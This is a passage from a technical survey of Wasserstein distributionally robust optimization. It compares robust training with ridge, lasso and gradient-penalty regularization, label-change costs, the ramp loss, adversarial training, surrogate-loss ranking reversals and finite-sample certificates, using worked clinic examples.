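The gradient formula describes a fixed model. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, let the model change with the radius. For $p>1$, they compute how fast the best achievable worst-case loss rises as the radius increases from zero. This rate is the gradient norm of the ERM solution, so to first order, robust training achieves no lower worst-case loss than keeping the ERM model.

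This is because ERM minimizes the training loss, so the loss is flat around its solution. Moving the parameters by a small $\varepsilon$ raises the training loss by on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ and lowers the penalty by on the order of $\rho\varepsilon$. The best $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\rho$, so the net gain is proportional to $\rho^2$.

Consider a regression with one feature whose mean square is 1. ERM gives a coefficient of 2 and an RMSE of 3, and the outcomes cannot change. The worst-case squared loss for the type-2 Wasserstein distance is as follows.

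| Radius | ERM model | Robust model | Robust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10.24 | 10.14 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 16.00 | 12.95 | 0.27 |

At radius 0.1, robust training shrinks the coefficient by 15% and lowers the worst-case loss by only 1%. At radius 0.5, it lowers the worst-case loss by 19% but shrinks the coefficient almost to zero.

Bartl and colleagues also give a formula for how the parameters move. In this example, the formula lowers the coefficient by $3\rho$. The result is 1.70 at radius 0.1, which is correct, and 0.50 at radius 0.5, which is too high. With several features, the square-root lasso shifts the coefficients by amounts that depend on how the features vary together, whereas the version with a Euclidean norm shrinks them all by the same proportion when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Bartl and colleagues compared the formula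 for the square-root lasso with exact solutions on 2,000 simulated observations with ten features and found a close fit.

The claim that retraining gains nothing fails when many models attain the lowest training loss, because the formula then uses the one with the smallest gradient norm. A large neural network can often fit its training set in many ways, and the choice among these solutions matters at first order. But one could make that choice with an explicit gradient penalty instead of solving a min-max problem.

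### Features with limits

When features are bounded, the worst-case loss can be lower than the value the penalty formula gives. Suppose the loss is $z$, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.9 in the training sample. For a type-1 ball of radius 0.2, the formula gives $0.9+0.2=1.1$, but the mean cannot exceed 1, so the worst-case loss is 1, only 0.1 above the training loss.

Regularization can overstate the worst-case loss more for some models than for others, which can affect the choice of model. Gao and colleagues give an example. The feature $z$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the loss is $(1-\theta(1-z))^2$ where the bracket is positive and zero elsewhere. A larger $\theta$ confines the loss to a narrower strip near $z=1$ but makes it steeper there, with a Lipschitz constant of $2\theta$. Their formulas give the following values for a type-1 ball of radius 0.02.

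| $\theta$ | Average loss | Average loss plus Lipschitz penalty | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.817 | 0.200 |

The penalized method picks $\theta\approx2.9$. For the robust method, every value from 5 upwards is optimal, because the adversary does the most damage by moving the nearest fifth of the mass to $z=1$, where the loss is 1 for every $\theta$. The model with $\theta=20$ is therefore optimal under the robust method but by far the worst of the three under the penalty. Still, the model that the penalty selects has a worst-case loss only about 4% above the best possible, and weakening the penalty from 0.02 to about 0.0067 would select $\theta=5$.

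Gao and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the equivalence can fail for type-1 balls. With high probability and up to small errors, the adversary adds at least a fixed fraction of the Lipschitz penalty to the loss. The fraction depends on how many training points have a slope close to the steepest one. If a model is steep only where there are almost no data, the fraction is small and the penalty is a poor guide to the worst-case loss.

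### Labels that can change

So far the adversary could not change labels. Suppose instead that changing a label counts the same as moving the features a distance $\kappa$. In a 2015 paper on distributionally robust logistic regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that the problem remains convex when $\kappa$ is finite.

The extra term follows from the duality formula that Gao and colleagues use throughout, which makes the certificate bound from the first section exact at the best price. For a type-1 ball, let $\lambda$ be the price per unit of distance. If $\lambda$ is below $\|\theta\|_*$, the highest loss net of the price is infinite, because the adversary profits from moving the features without end. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|\theta\|_*$, moving the features never pays, and the only remaining question is whether to flip the label. Flipping turns the margin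 $m_i$ into $-m_i$, and the logistic loss has the convenient property that $L(-m_i)-L(m_i)=m_i$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(m_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,m_i-\kappa\lambda)\Big\}.$$

The last sum is new and involves only points that the model classifies correctly with a large margin, because changing their labels raises the loss most. If every margin is below $\kappa\|\theta\|_*$, the sum is zero, which leaves the ordinary norm penalty.

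In the running example, $\|\theta\|_*=2$, the radius is 0.1 and every margin is 1.05, so flipping a label raises that point's loss by 1.05. If a flip counts as moving one unit, then $\kappa\|\theta\|_*=2$ exceeds this gain, no flip is worthwhile, and the worst-case loss is 0.50 as before. If a flip counts as moving only 0.25 units, the adversary can flip 40% of the labels, and the worst-case loss is $0.30+0.4\times1.05=0.72$.

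A finite label cost thus protects against changed class proportions, which the norm penalty does not. If influenza rises from 5% to 20% of coughs, any plan that turns one distribution into the other must change at least 15% of the labels, which adds at least $0.15\kappa$ to the transport cost before it moves any features. A small $\kappa$ puts both the January clinic and a clinic with 15% of its records mislabelled inside the ball, so the method guards against both, even when mislabelling is not a concern.

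In regression, Gao and colleagues let both features and outcomes move in a type-1 Wasserstein ball and add the two distances. For absolute error, the penalty becomes $\rho\max(\|\theta\|_*,1)$. When $\|\theta\|_*<1$, the adversary increases the loss more by moving outcomes than by moving features, so the penalty is constant and does not shrink the coefficients.

### Classification error as the loss

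People usually judge a classifier by its error rate but train it with a surrogate such as the logistic loss. An adversary that tries to raise the error rate directly gains nothing by moving a point past the decision boundary, because the zero-one loss there has already reached its maximum of 1.

To make the classifier get a correctly classified point wrong, the adversary must then move the point to the nearest misclassified input, so it starts with the points that have the shortest distance to move. Suppose a classifier gets one of ten training points wrong. Of the other nine, three lie 0.2, 0.3, and 0.5 from the boundary, and six lie at least 0.8 away. With a type-1 radius of 0.1, the adversary can move the ten points a total distance of 1.0. It pushes the three nearest correctly classified points across the boundary, and the error rate rises from 10% to 40%.

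Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that, for linear classifiers, minimizing this worst-case error is equivalent to minimizing a regularized ramp loss. With labels fixed, one can write the problem as

$$\min_w\;\rho\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big\{1,\max(0,\,1-y_iw^\top x_i)\big\}.$$

The ramp loss is the hinge loss capped at 1. The direction of $w$ sets the decision boundary, and its length sets how wide a band around the boundary counts as too close. The norm penalty therefore reappears, but the adversary has also changed the loss from a jump at the boundary to a slope beside it. Simply adding a norm penalty to the classification error would achieve nothing, since multiplying all the coefficients by 0.001 shrinks the penalty but leaves every prediction the same.

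Ho-Nguyen and Wright also describe the method as minimizing a conditional value-at-risk of the distance to misclassification, which is an average over the worst cases, here the points nearest the boundary. In the example of ten points, the four nearest (counting the misclassified one as zero) have an average distance of 0.25, and four tenths of that is 0.1, exactly the radius. A maximum-margin classifier maximizes only the distance to the nearest point.

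The ceiling makes the problem nonconvex, so an algorithm could get stuck at a poor solution. In their experiments, standard descent methods still appeared to reach the global minimum, which they prove is the only stationary point for a certain class of distributions.

In a large population, the amount by which a shift can raise the error rate depends on how many patients are near the boundary. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit Yang and Gao (2022) with relating the regularization effect of this loss to the radius and the density of data there. For a rough calculation, suppose the density of correctly classified patients near the boundary is $h$ per unit of distance. Pushing everyone within distance $a$ across the boundary raises the error rate by $ha$ and moves patients by $ha^2/2$ on average. A type-1 ball limits that average to its radius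 $\rho$, so the error rate can rise by $\sqrt{2\rho h}$. With $h=0.5$ and a radius of 0.01 units, the rise is ten percentage points. A robust classifier therefore benefits from placing its boundary where there are few patients, which no norm of the coefficients can express.

If one keeps the surrogate loss, it can rank models very badly. Le and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and several other losses, a model with no robust classification error can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is wrong almost everywhere. For example, take a type-$\infty$ ball and two models whose scores do not change under any perturbation the ball allows. Model A gives each of 100 patients a margin of 0.001, so it is always right and has a log loss of 0.6926. Model B gives 99 patients a margin of $-0.001$ and one patient a very large positive margin, so it is wrong 99% of the time but has a lower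 log loss of about 0.687.

They proved that such reversals exist for some pair of models, and the pair above is contrived. But they also found pairs of trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 whose ranking by cross-entropy under an attack was the opposite of their ranking by error. The same reversal occurs at radius zero, so it also affects ERM and regularization and does not come from robustness. A bound on the surrogate can still be useful. The log loss is at least $\log2\approx0.693$ whenever a binary classifier is wrong, so a worst-case log loss of 0.1 limits the worst-case error rate to about 14%. For models A and B, however, the limit is above 99%.

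### Moving every point by at most the radius

In a type-$\infty$ ball, the adversary has no shared budget to divide among points, so the worst-case loss splits into separate problems:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{\|x-x_i\|\le\rho}\ell\big(\theta;(x,y_i)\big).$$

Gao and colleagues point out that this is the objective of adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's loss and then trains the model on the altered images. Engineers already used adversarial training to protect image classifiers against tampering. The robust method again restates an existing one, but here the existing method is not a norm penalty.

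Adversarial training and the type-1 norm penalty differ even for a linear score. The adversary lowers every margin by $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, which is 0.2 in the running example. Under logistic loss, this adds about 0.0015 to the loss for a patient with a margin of 5 and 0.19 for a patient with a margin of $-3$. The type-1 norm penalty adds 0.2 to the average loss, however well the model fits. Adversarial training therefore does almost nothing to shrink the coefficients once the model classifies everyone correctly and confidently.

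For small radii, adversarial training is close to penalizing the average gradient norm, as Gao and colleagues prove for piecewise smooth networks. With finite types, the adversary can also leave some images alone and perturb others more, which adversarial training does not allow. Le and colleagues built an attack that optimizes how much of each image's probability mass to move, and to which candidate images. At type 2, adding this step to an earlier Wasserstein attack that moved each image whole lowered the measured accuracy further. A network trained against equal perturbations of every image may therefore be less robust than it appears to distributions in a type-2 ball of the same radius.

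### Regularization, or something more general

Two readings of these results are defensible. Gao and colleagues treat what they call "variation regularization" as a new family of penalties that depend on both the data and the model. Bartl and colleagues treat the robust problem as basic and obtain the penalty as its derivative at radius zero.

The first reading is right about small radii, where adding a gradient norm to the training loss gives nearly the same model. The ramp loss and the label term are also explicit formulas that an analyst could use without assuming an adversary. But if "regularization" covers every quantity that depends on the data and the model, then robust learning is regularization by definition, as the first section noted. That claim no longer supports the charge that robust learning is the lasso renamed. Increasing the lasso's penalty, for example, does not protect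 against changed labels.

The second reading is mathematically correct, since the norm penalty appears only under particular losses, costs and supports. But a more general problem need not give better models. In the example with bounded features, the penalty was badly wrong for some of the models, yet the exact method improved the worst case by only 4% over that penalty. The clearest addition comes from the label cost, and it results from a decision to include a new kind of shift in the ball. Once someone has derived the extra term, anyone can use it as a regularizer.

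For deep networks at larger radii, there is usually no explicit formula for the penalty, because the gradient approximation is no longer accurate and the exact worst-case loss has no closed form. Training then requires a search for inputs that raise the loss. The resulting increase in loss can still be called a penalty, but its size can only be found by solving the adversary's maximization problem.

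## Does a regularized model carry the same certificate?

Every fitted model has a certificate, whether it came from ridge regression, robust training or guesswork. The earlier proof of the upper bound for logistic regression started with a fixed model and used only its training loss and how fast that loss can change. In general, for any distribution $Q$ at type-1 distance $r$ from the sample,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+r\,\mathrm{Lip}(\theta),$$

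where $\mathrm{Lip}(\theta)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's loss as a function of the data point. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how anyone chose $\theta$.

Suppose a clinic fits its diabetes model by logistic regression with a ridge penalty and gets the coefficients and training loss of the running example. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, the expected loss is at most $0.30+2r$. At $r=0.1$ the bound is 0.50, the same as for a robustly trained model with these coefficients. If distance is Euclidean, the bound at the same radius is 0.46. Both types of bound hold at every radius, even if the clinic didn't consider a radius when fitting the model.

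The ridge model's certificate is also as tight as the robust model's, because with fixed labels and unbounded features, the type-1 worst case equals the bound for every $\theta$. After training, the clinic can extend its certificate to changed labels by computing the worst case with a finite label cost.

The argument extends beyond linear models. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) writes the robust problem as two nested minimizations, one over the decision and one over the multiplier on the transport constraint. The minimization over the multiplier gives the worst-case loss of a fixed decision, so someone who already has a model can skip the minimization over decisions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give programs that compute a worst-case distribution for an already fitted linear model, and they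 suggest using it for stress tests. They also compute confidence intervals for the misclassification rate of any fixed classifier.

### Ridge strength and radius

Besides carrying a certificate, a regularized model in a convex linear problem is often the same model that robust training would have produced at some radius.

To see this, let $V(t)$ be the lowest training loss among models whose norm is at most $t$. For a convex loss of a linear score, $V$ falls as $t$ grows, but more and more slowly. Choosing a penalized model then amounts to choosing $t$. With the penalty $\rho\|\theta\|$, a small increase in $t$ is worthwhile as long as the training loss falls at a rate above $\rho$. With the ridge penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, the rate must exceed $2\lambda t$. So a ridge solution with norm $t$ also solves the norm-penalized problem with

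$$\rho=2\lambda t.$$

Suppose a model has one feature and no intercept. In the sample, the feature is 1 or $-1$ and has the same sign as the label for 80% of patients.

| Coefficient | Radius that selects it | Ridge strength that selects it | Bound at $r=0$ | Bound at $r=0.1$ | Bound at $r=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.778 |
| 0.847 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.696 |
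| 0.405 | 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.592 | 0.632 | 0.673 |

Ridge regression with strength 0.059 gives the robust model for radius 0.1, with the same certificate. In the running example, if the clinic used a ridge strength of 0.05, its model's Euclidean norm of 1.58 would correspond to a radius of $2\times0.05\times1.58\approx0.158$. That model would also solve the robust problem for that radius, with a certified loss of about 0.55.

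The conversion uses the norm of the fitted model, so it can only be done after fitting. A second clinic that uses the same ridge strength and gets a norm of 0.5 has solved the problem for a radius of only 0.05. The paths also differ at one end, since in the table's example any radius of 0.3 or more sets the coefficient to zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks it towards zero without reaching it.

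The argument has two more serious limits. First, it does not cover neural networks, because without convexity $V$ may fall slowly and then quickly again, and a squared penalty can select a model that no multiple of the plain norm would select. Second, the norms must match. Ridge regression follows the robust path for Euclidean distance, but if distance means the largest change in any single feature, the robust path is that of the lasso penalty. A ridge model still has a certificate for that distance, but it may not be the best model at any radius.

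### What the robust formulation adds

The robust formulation minimizes the certificate. In the table, the model trained at radius 0.1 has the lowest bound at $r=0.1$, about 4% below that of ERM. The model trained at 0.2 has a lower bound than it at $r=0.2$, and so does ERM at $r=0$. The advantage therefore depends on training at the radius of interest. It holds only over ERM and badly chosen ridge penalties, because the ridge path contains the same models.

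A common argument for the robust method is that it reports a less optimistic objective than ERM and performs better on new data. Villuendas and colleagues found this pattern in traffic assignment and in choosing the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and they report that ERM tends to "over-promise and under-perform". But anyone can keep the ERM decision and report its worst-case loss instead of its training loss, and the over-promising would shrink or disappear. Only the difference in performance is evidence for robust training, and a fair test of that would include a regularized competitor.

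Wasserstein robust learning also links the penalty's norm to a stated transport cost. Suppose two models with 100 features have the same training loss. A ridge model has a coefficient of 0.1 on every feature, and a lasso model has 0.5 on four features and zero on the rest. Both have a Euclidean norm of 1, so their Euclidean certificates are identical. But the coefficients sum to 10 in the ridge model and to 2 in the lasso model. If all features can each drift by 0.1 at once, as when a laboratory recalibrates its instruments, the ridge model's bound rises by 1.0 and the lasso model's by only 0.2.

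People often choose the lasso because they want a model with few features. The robust interpretation justifies the penalty by how far the data might shift, so they can adjust it when some features might shift more than others. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) recommends a weighted norm when the coordinates of the data are on very different scales. Many analysts already make a choice of this kind when they standardize the features out of habit before fitting a penalized model. If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, standardizing treats a 15-year shift in age as equal to a shift of one standard deviation in weight.

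Regularization can instead be interpreted as a prior belief about the coefficients, with a ridge penalty corresponding to a Gaussian prior and a lasso penalty to a Laplace prior. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that such priors remain somewhat arbitrary. A transport cost is also somewhat arbitrary, though a clinic probably knows more about how its measurements drift than about the distribution of regression coefficients. The robust interpretation also reveals the hidden assumption that moving outcomes has infinite cost. In regression, this means every distribution in the ball contains only outcomes already in the sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this model counterintuitive and prefer a finite cost.

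Read as a radius, the penalty weight also has a unit, so it can be compared with observed differences. If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, a radius of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 years. Recoding age from standard deviations to years multiplies the radius by 15, as it would any length, but multiplies the equivalent ridge strength by 225. If patients at another clinic are 3 years older on average, the distance between the two clinics is at least 0.2 standard deviations, so a certificate for radius 0.1 does not cover the other clinic.

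This benefit depends on how the radius is chosen. Most people choose a penalty weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the source data and scores it on the rest. If the norms match, someone who chooses the radius this way searches the same path of models as a ridge user, with the same scores, and ends up with the same model apart from differences due to grid spacing.

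The chosen radius then measures how much shrinkage helped on source data, not future shift. It will usually get smaller as the clinic collects more patients, however far away the target is. The certificate at the chosen radius is still valid, but there is no reason to think that the target lies inside the ball.

The certificate's radius is better chosen separately from the training radius. A clinic can tune its model however it likes, then set $r$ from the differences it has seen between sites or years, and report $0.30+2r$. The bound holds for all models and all radii at once, so tuning the model does not invalidate it.

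The bound is centred on a sample, though, not the population. If the sample is the training data, the bound starts from a training loss that overfitting has made too low. Once the model is fixed, the clinic can instead centre the ball on patients whose records weren't used to fit it. If the model's average log loss on those patients is 0.34, the clinic can report $0.34+2r$. These patients are still a finite sample, so $r$ has to cover sampling error as well as any later shift.

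### From expected loss to accuracy

The clinic's certificate limits the expected log loss, but the clinic probably cares more about how many patients the model misclassifies. Each misclassification has a log loss of at least 0.693, so a certified loss of 0.50 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 72%.

The true worst case is far better than the certificate on the log loss shows. Every patient in the running example has a margin of 1.05, and the dual norm of the weights is 2, so each is about 0.53 units from the decision boundary. With a type-1 radius of 0.1, the adversary can push at most $0.1/0.53$ of them across, or 19%. This calculation also works for any linear classifier, however it was trained.

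A lower certified loss also doesn't always mean a lower worst-case error rate, as the earlier reversals showed. Le and colleagues prove that the only losses that rule out such reversals are positive multiples of the classification error, plus a constant that may depend on the label. They fix the labels and a Wasserstein type, and require the worst-case loss to rank any two models in the same order as their worst-case error rates, for every sample and every positive radius.

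They illustrate the restriction with a model that gives every input a score of $t > 0$ for the correct class and 0 for the other. The model is always right, however the features move, so its worst-case error rate is zero at every radius. But its log loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.644 for $t=0.1$ and 0.049 for $t=3$. A loss that follows the error rate would be the same for both values of $t$.

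Such differences among correct answers make reversals possible. The proof extends a reversal at radius zero to positive radii by placing the training points far apart and keeping the scores constant around each, so the adversary can change very little.

Their other theorem is the source of the extreme reversals mentioned earlier, in which the surrogate ranks a model with a worst-case error rate near 100% above one with no worst-case error. It holds for every positive radius and for any loss under which correct answers can have a lower loss than any error but can also have a loss as high as that of the mildest error. Hinge loss, exponential loss and cross-entropy all meet this condition.

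The construction for finite types needs only one training point. With a type-1 ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move 99% of the mass to a location 0.101 units from that point. The bad model is barely wrong at that location and confidently right everywhere else. Its worst-case error rate is 99%, but its worst-case log loss is about $0.99\times0.693\approx0.686$, which is lower than the loss of almost 0.693 for a model that is barely right everywhere. The bad model makes no errors on the training sample, so its training error does not reveal the problem.

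The theorems allow any measurable scoring function, including one that is wrong at a single isolated point, which no sensible training procedure would produce. Rankings may agree more often within a narrower class, such as linear models, so experiments on trained networks matter. Le and colleagues compared a pretrained reference network with eight others on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, measuring distance by the largest pixel change, with a radius of 8/255. They single out one of the eight, which on the full test set of 10,000 images had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network for types 1, 2 and $\infty$.

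They also produced the extreme reversal for each of the eight pairs, in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error rate of 100% and the other had 0%. But the reference distribution was a single image that they selected to show this. Their figures also come from the strongest attack they could construct, which gives a lower bound on the worst case and not a certificate. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how often a reversal would lead a user to choose the wrong model.

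Reversals affect regularization too, but they make minimizing the certificate less valuable. A ridge model with a slightly higher certified log loss than its robust competitor may have a lower worst-case error rate.

### An earlier result for reweighting

An older paper, *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016), sounds similar but makes a different claim. It studies sets based on f-divergences, a family that includes Kullback–Leibler. In these sets, the adversary can reweight the data points but cannot move them.

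If the loss is the classification error, such an adversary sees only which points the model gets right and which it gets wrong, and it shifts weight to the wrong ones. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate $e$. For the Pearson divergence, which limits the average squared change in the weights to $\delta$, the worst case is

$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 100%. With $\delta=0.5$, an error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The model with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate, so robustness gives no reason to choose another. As Hu and colleagues point out, someone who tunes a penalty by the worst-case error rate will just pick the penalty with the lowest ordinary error.

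The worst-case error rate over a Wasserstein ball can differ between such models because it depends on how far each point is from the boundary. In the earlier example of ten points, a radius of 0.1 raised the error rate from 10% to 40% because three correctly classified points were close to the boundary. If all nine correctly classified points were 0.8 units away, the same radius would raise it only to 22.5%. The equivalence that Hu and colleagues found for the classification error therefore does not hold for Wasserstein balls.

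They also consider surrogate losses. They prove that if the true source distribution is known and the classifier is unrestricted, some minimizer of the worst-case surrogate loss makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the source. With finite data and a differentiable loss, any solution of the reweighted problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. In regression, where people train and judge a model by the same loss, the steeper loss can bring real robustness. They argue that in classification it mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

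Hu and colleagues claim that training ends at a classifier that suits the source distribution, while Le and colleagues make a claim about how a worst-case surrogate ranks two given models. The results are compatible because a loss can have the right minimizer among all possible classifiers and still misrank two imperfect ones.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom as well as to the loss, so they restrict the adversary. The user sorts the data into groups, and the adversary may change only the groups' proportions. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. Unrestricted reweighting had a higher average test error than ERM on all eight. On a dataset of letters, the worst error rate over the allowed changes in class proportions was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for unrestricted reweighting and 22.5% for the restricted version. But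 the restricted version raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. On another dataset, satimage, it raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2% to 32.2% without improving the worst case.

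## What does the robust method guarantee when deployment data match the training data?

Suppose a clinic's future patients come from the same distribution as its training sample. Advocates of the robust method claim that the worst-case loss it computes is a valid upper bound on the model's true expected loss, and that the robust model has a lower true loss than the ERM model. Most of the theorems support only the first claim, which can hold even if the robust model is no better than the ERM model.

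### Covering the source distribution

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) makes the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the source distribution $P_S$ with high probability. When the ball contains $P_S$, each model's true loss is at most its worst-case loss over the ball, even if the model was trained on the data and overfits badly. Balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot provide this guarantee for continuous data, because they contain only distributions that assign positive probability to every training point, and a continuous source assigns zero probability to each point.

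The radius this takes depends on $d$, which from here on is the number of coordinates in a data point. For a type-1 ball, more than two coordinates and a source whose tails decay fast enough, the radius

$$\rho=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d}$$

is enough to contain the source with probability at least $1-\beta$, once $n$ is large. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on the source's tails. Because of the exponent, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data. For $d=10$ that is 1,024 times, so a clinic with 1,000 patients would need about a million.

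The rate is this slow because a sample leaves a high-dimensional space mostly empty. Suppose each record holds nine features and a numerical outcome, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the distance between two records is the largest difference in any of the ten numbers. The points within 0.2 of a record fill a cube with sides of 0.4, which has a volume of $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. A thousand such cubes fill at most 10.5% of the space. At least 89.5% of the source's mass is therefore more than 0.2 away from every record, so the Wasserstein distance between sample and source is at least $0.895\times0.2\approx0.18$. With 1,024,000 records, the same argument with cubes half as wide gives a lower bound of about 0.09.

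If a linear model predicts the outcome with coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1, and outcomes can move too, its absolute error has a Lipschitz constant of 2. With 1,000 records, the clinic would have to add at least 0.36 to the training loss to get its bound. That bound isn't useful, because predicting 0.5 for everybody has an expected error of only 0.25.

In classification, the argument that the Wasserstein ball contains the source distribution also requires a finite transport cost for changing a label. If that cost is infinite, any chance difference in class proportions between the training sample and the source distribution puts the source outside the ball.

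A better proof would not make the coverage radius shrink much faster, since *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the rate as essentially optimal. It also notes that covering the source is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, because the worst-case loss may be a valid bound even when the source lies outside the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that their radius gives over-conservative solutions, both for this reason and because its constants are larger than necessary and its formula ignores the training data. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping. This is sensible, but their theorem does not apply to a radius chosen that way.

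They also prove that the robust solution converges to the best possible one as the sample grows and the radius shrinks at a suitable rate. They note that ERM does the same under standard conditions. This result is therefore no reason to prefer the robust method.

### Smaller radii

Coverage requires a large radius because it controls far more than the losses of the models in question. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that the type-1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two, taken over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest training record, which averages zero on the sample and at least 0.18 under the source in the example above. No linear regression has a loss that resembles this function, so a clinic that fits linear regressions need not guard against it.

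Blanchet, Kang and Murthy use this slack in their profile method, which requires only that the ball contain some distribution for which the truly optimal parameter is also optimal. For fixed $d$, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is then enough.

Estimating a mean by squared error shows why. The optimal parameter under any distribution is that distribution's mean, so the ball only has to contain a distribution with the source's mean. The nearest such distribution shifts every training record by the same amount, and its distance from the training data is the sampling error of the mean. For the ten uniform numbers and 1,000 records, a radius of 0.026 is enough 95% of the time, while containing the source itself takes a radius of at least 0.18.

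The profile method, though, gives a confidence region for the optimal parameter, not a bound on the trained model's loss. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits the method as the first rule for choosing the radius that avoids the curse of dimensionality, but objects that it is mostly valid only as $n$ goes to infinity with $d$ fixed. This is a serious limitation because robust methods are supposed to help when data are scarce.

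For linear models and type-1 balls, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a finite-sample bound that holds for all the models at once, again with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues remark that the proof relies heavily on the equivalence with a penalized model. They use the linear score directly instead, and get the same rate for every Wasserstein type and for risk measures other than the average loss.

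Gao drops the linear score and bounds the loss itself. The starting point is a single model, fixed in advance. If the source satisfies a condition known as a transportation-information inequality, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\ell]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}\;\mathrm{Lip}(\theta),$$

where $\tau$ measures how widely the source is spread. Any source with bounded support satisfies the type-1 condition, and so do unbounded sources with tails as light as a Gaussian's. The second term is a Lipschitz penalty with a weight of $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$, so it plays the role of a radius, and the number of coordinates does not appear in its exponent.

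Training searches over many models, so the bound must hold for all of them. Gao covers the parameter set with a fine grid and applies the inequality at every grid point. Making it hold at all the points at once raises the radius to order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and leaves an error term of order $1/n$. A more refined argument, which concentrates on models whose losses vary little with the data, removes the dependence on dimension in some applications.

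The table below gives the radii for the example at roughly 95% confidence. The last row assumes ten parameters ranging over a set of diameter 4.

| What the radius must achieve | 1,000 records | 1,024,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the source | at least 0.18 | at least 0.09 |
| Contain a distribution with the right means | 0.026 | 0.0008 |
| Bound the loss of one fixed model | 0.077 | 0.0024 |
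| Bound the loss of every model in the set | 0.43 | 0.018 |

With a million records, the radius in the last row is at most a fifth of what coverage requires. With a thousand records, the radius is 0.43, which is too large to be useful. The refined argument may give a tighter bound in a particular case, but a faster rate does not by itself make the bound useful at the sample sizes many clinics have.

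### Comparison with bounds for penalized models

Statisticians have long had bounds of this form for ordinary penalized models. For a linear score and a loss with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the standard allowance for overfitting is proportional to the norm of the coefficients times the size of the features, divided by $\sqrt n$. The allowance in a robust bound with a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is also proportional to a norm divided by $\sqrt n$.

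Gao's inequality also has no better constants than Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound for averages of bounded quantities, which covers a single fixed model when the data are bounded. In the example, with a Lipschitz constant of 2 and 1,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 0.077. Gao's stated constant for bounded data gives 0.155, twice as much. A sharper constant would match Hoeffding's bound but not improve on it. The advantage of Gao's inequality is that it also covers unbounded data, though Gao attributes the type-1 version for a fixed model to earlier work.

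The type-2 version can be much tighter because it replaces the Lipschitz constant with the root mean square of the gradient norms. In the running logistic example, where every margin is 1.05 and the dual norm is 2, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the gradient norm is 0.52, so the main allowance is about a quarter as large for the same $\tau$. But the type-2 version requires a stronger condition on the source and a smooth loss, and it adds a term of order $1/n$.

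However, regularization without an adversary also has this guarantee. Gao proves the type-2 bound for both robust training and ERM with a gradient penalty. In the type-1 case, Gao first proves the bound for ERM with a Lipschitz penalty, then derives the bound for the robust method by also assuming that the worst-case loss equals the penalized loss, so the penalized model has the guarantee under weaker conditions. None of these results gives robust training a tighter bound than the matching penalty.

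### Does the robust model perform better?

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that, in large samples, the robustly trained model is no better than one trained by empirical optimization, as measured by excess loss under the source distribution. The result applies to smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, as the sample grows and the radius or penalty shrinks to zero at any rate.

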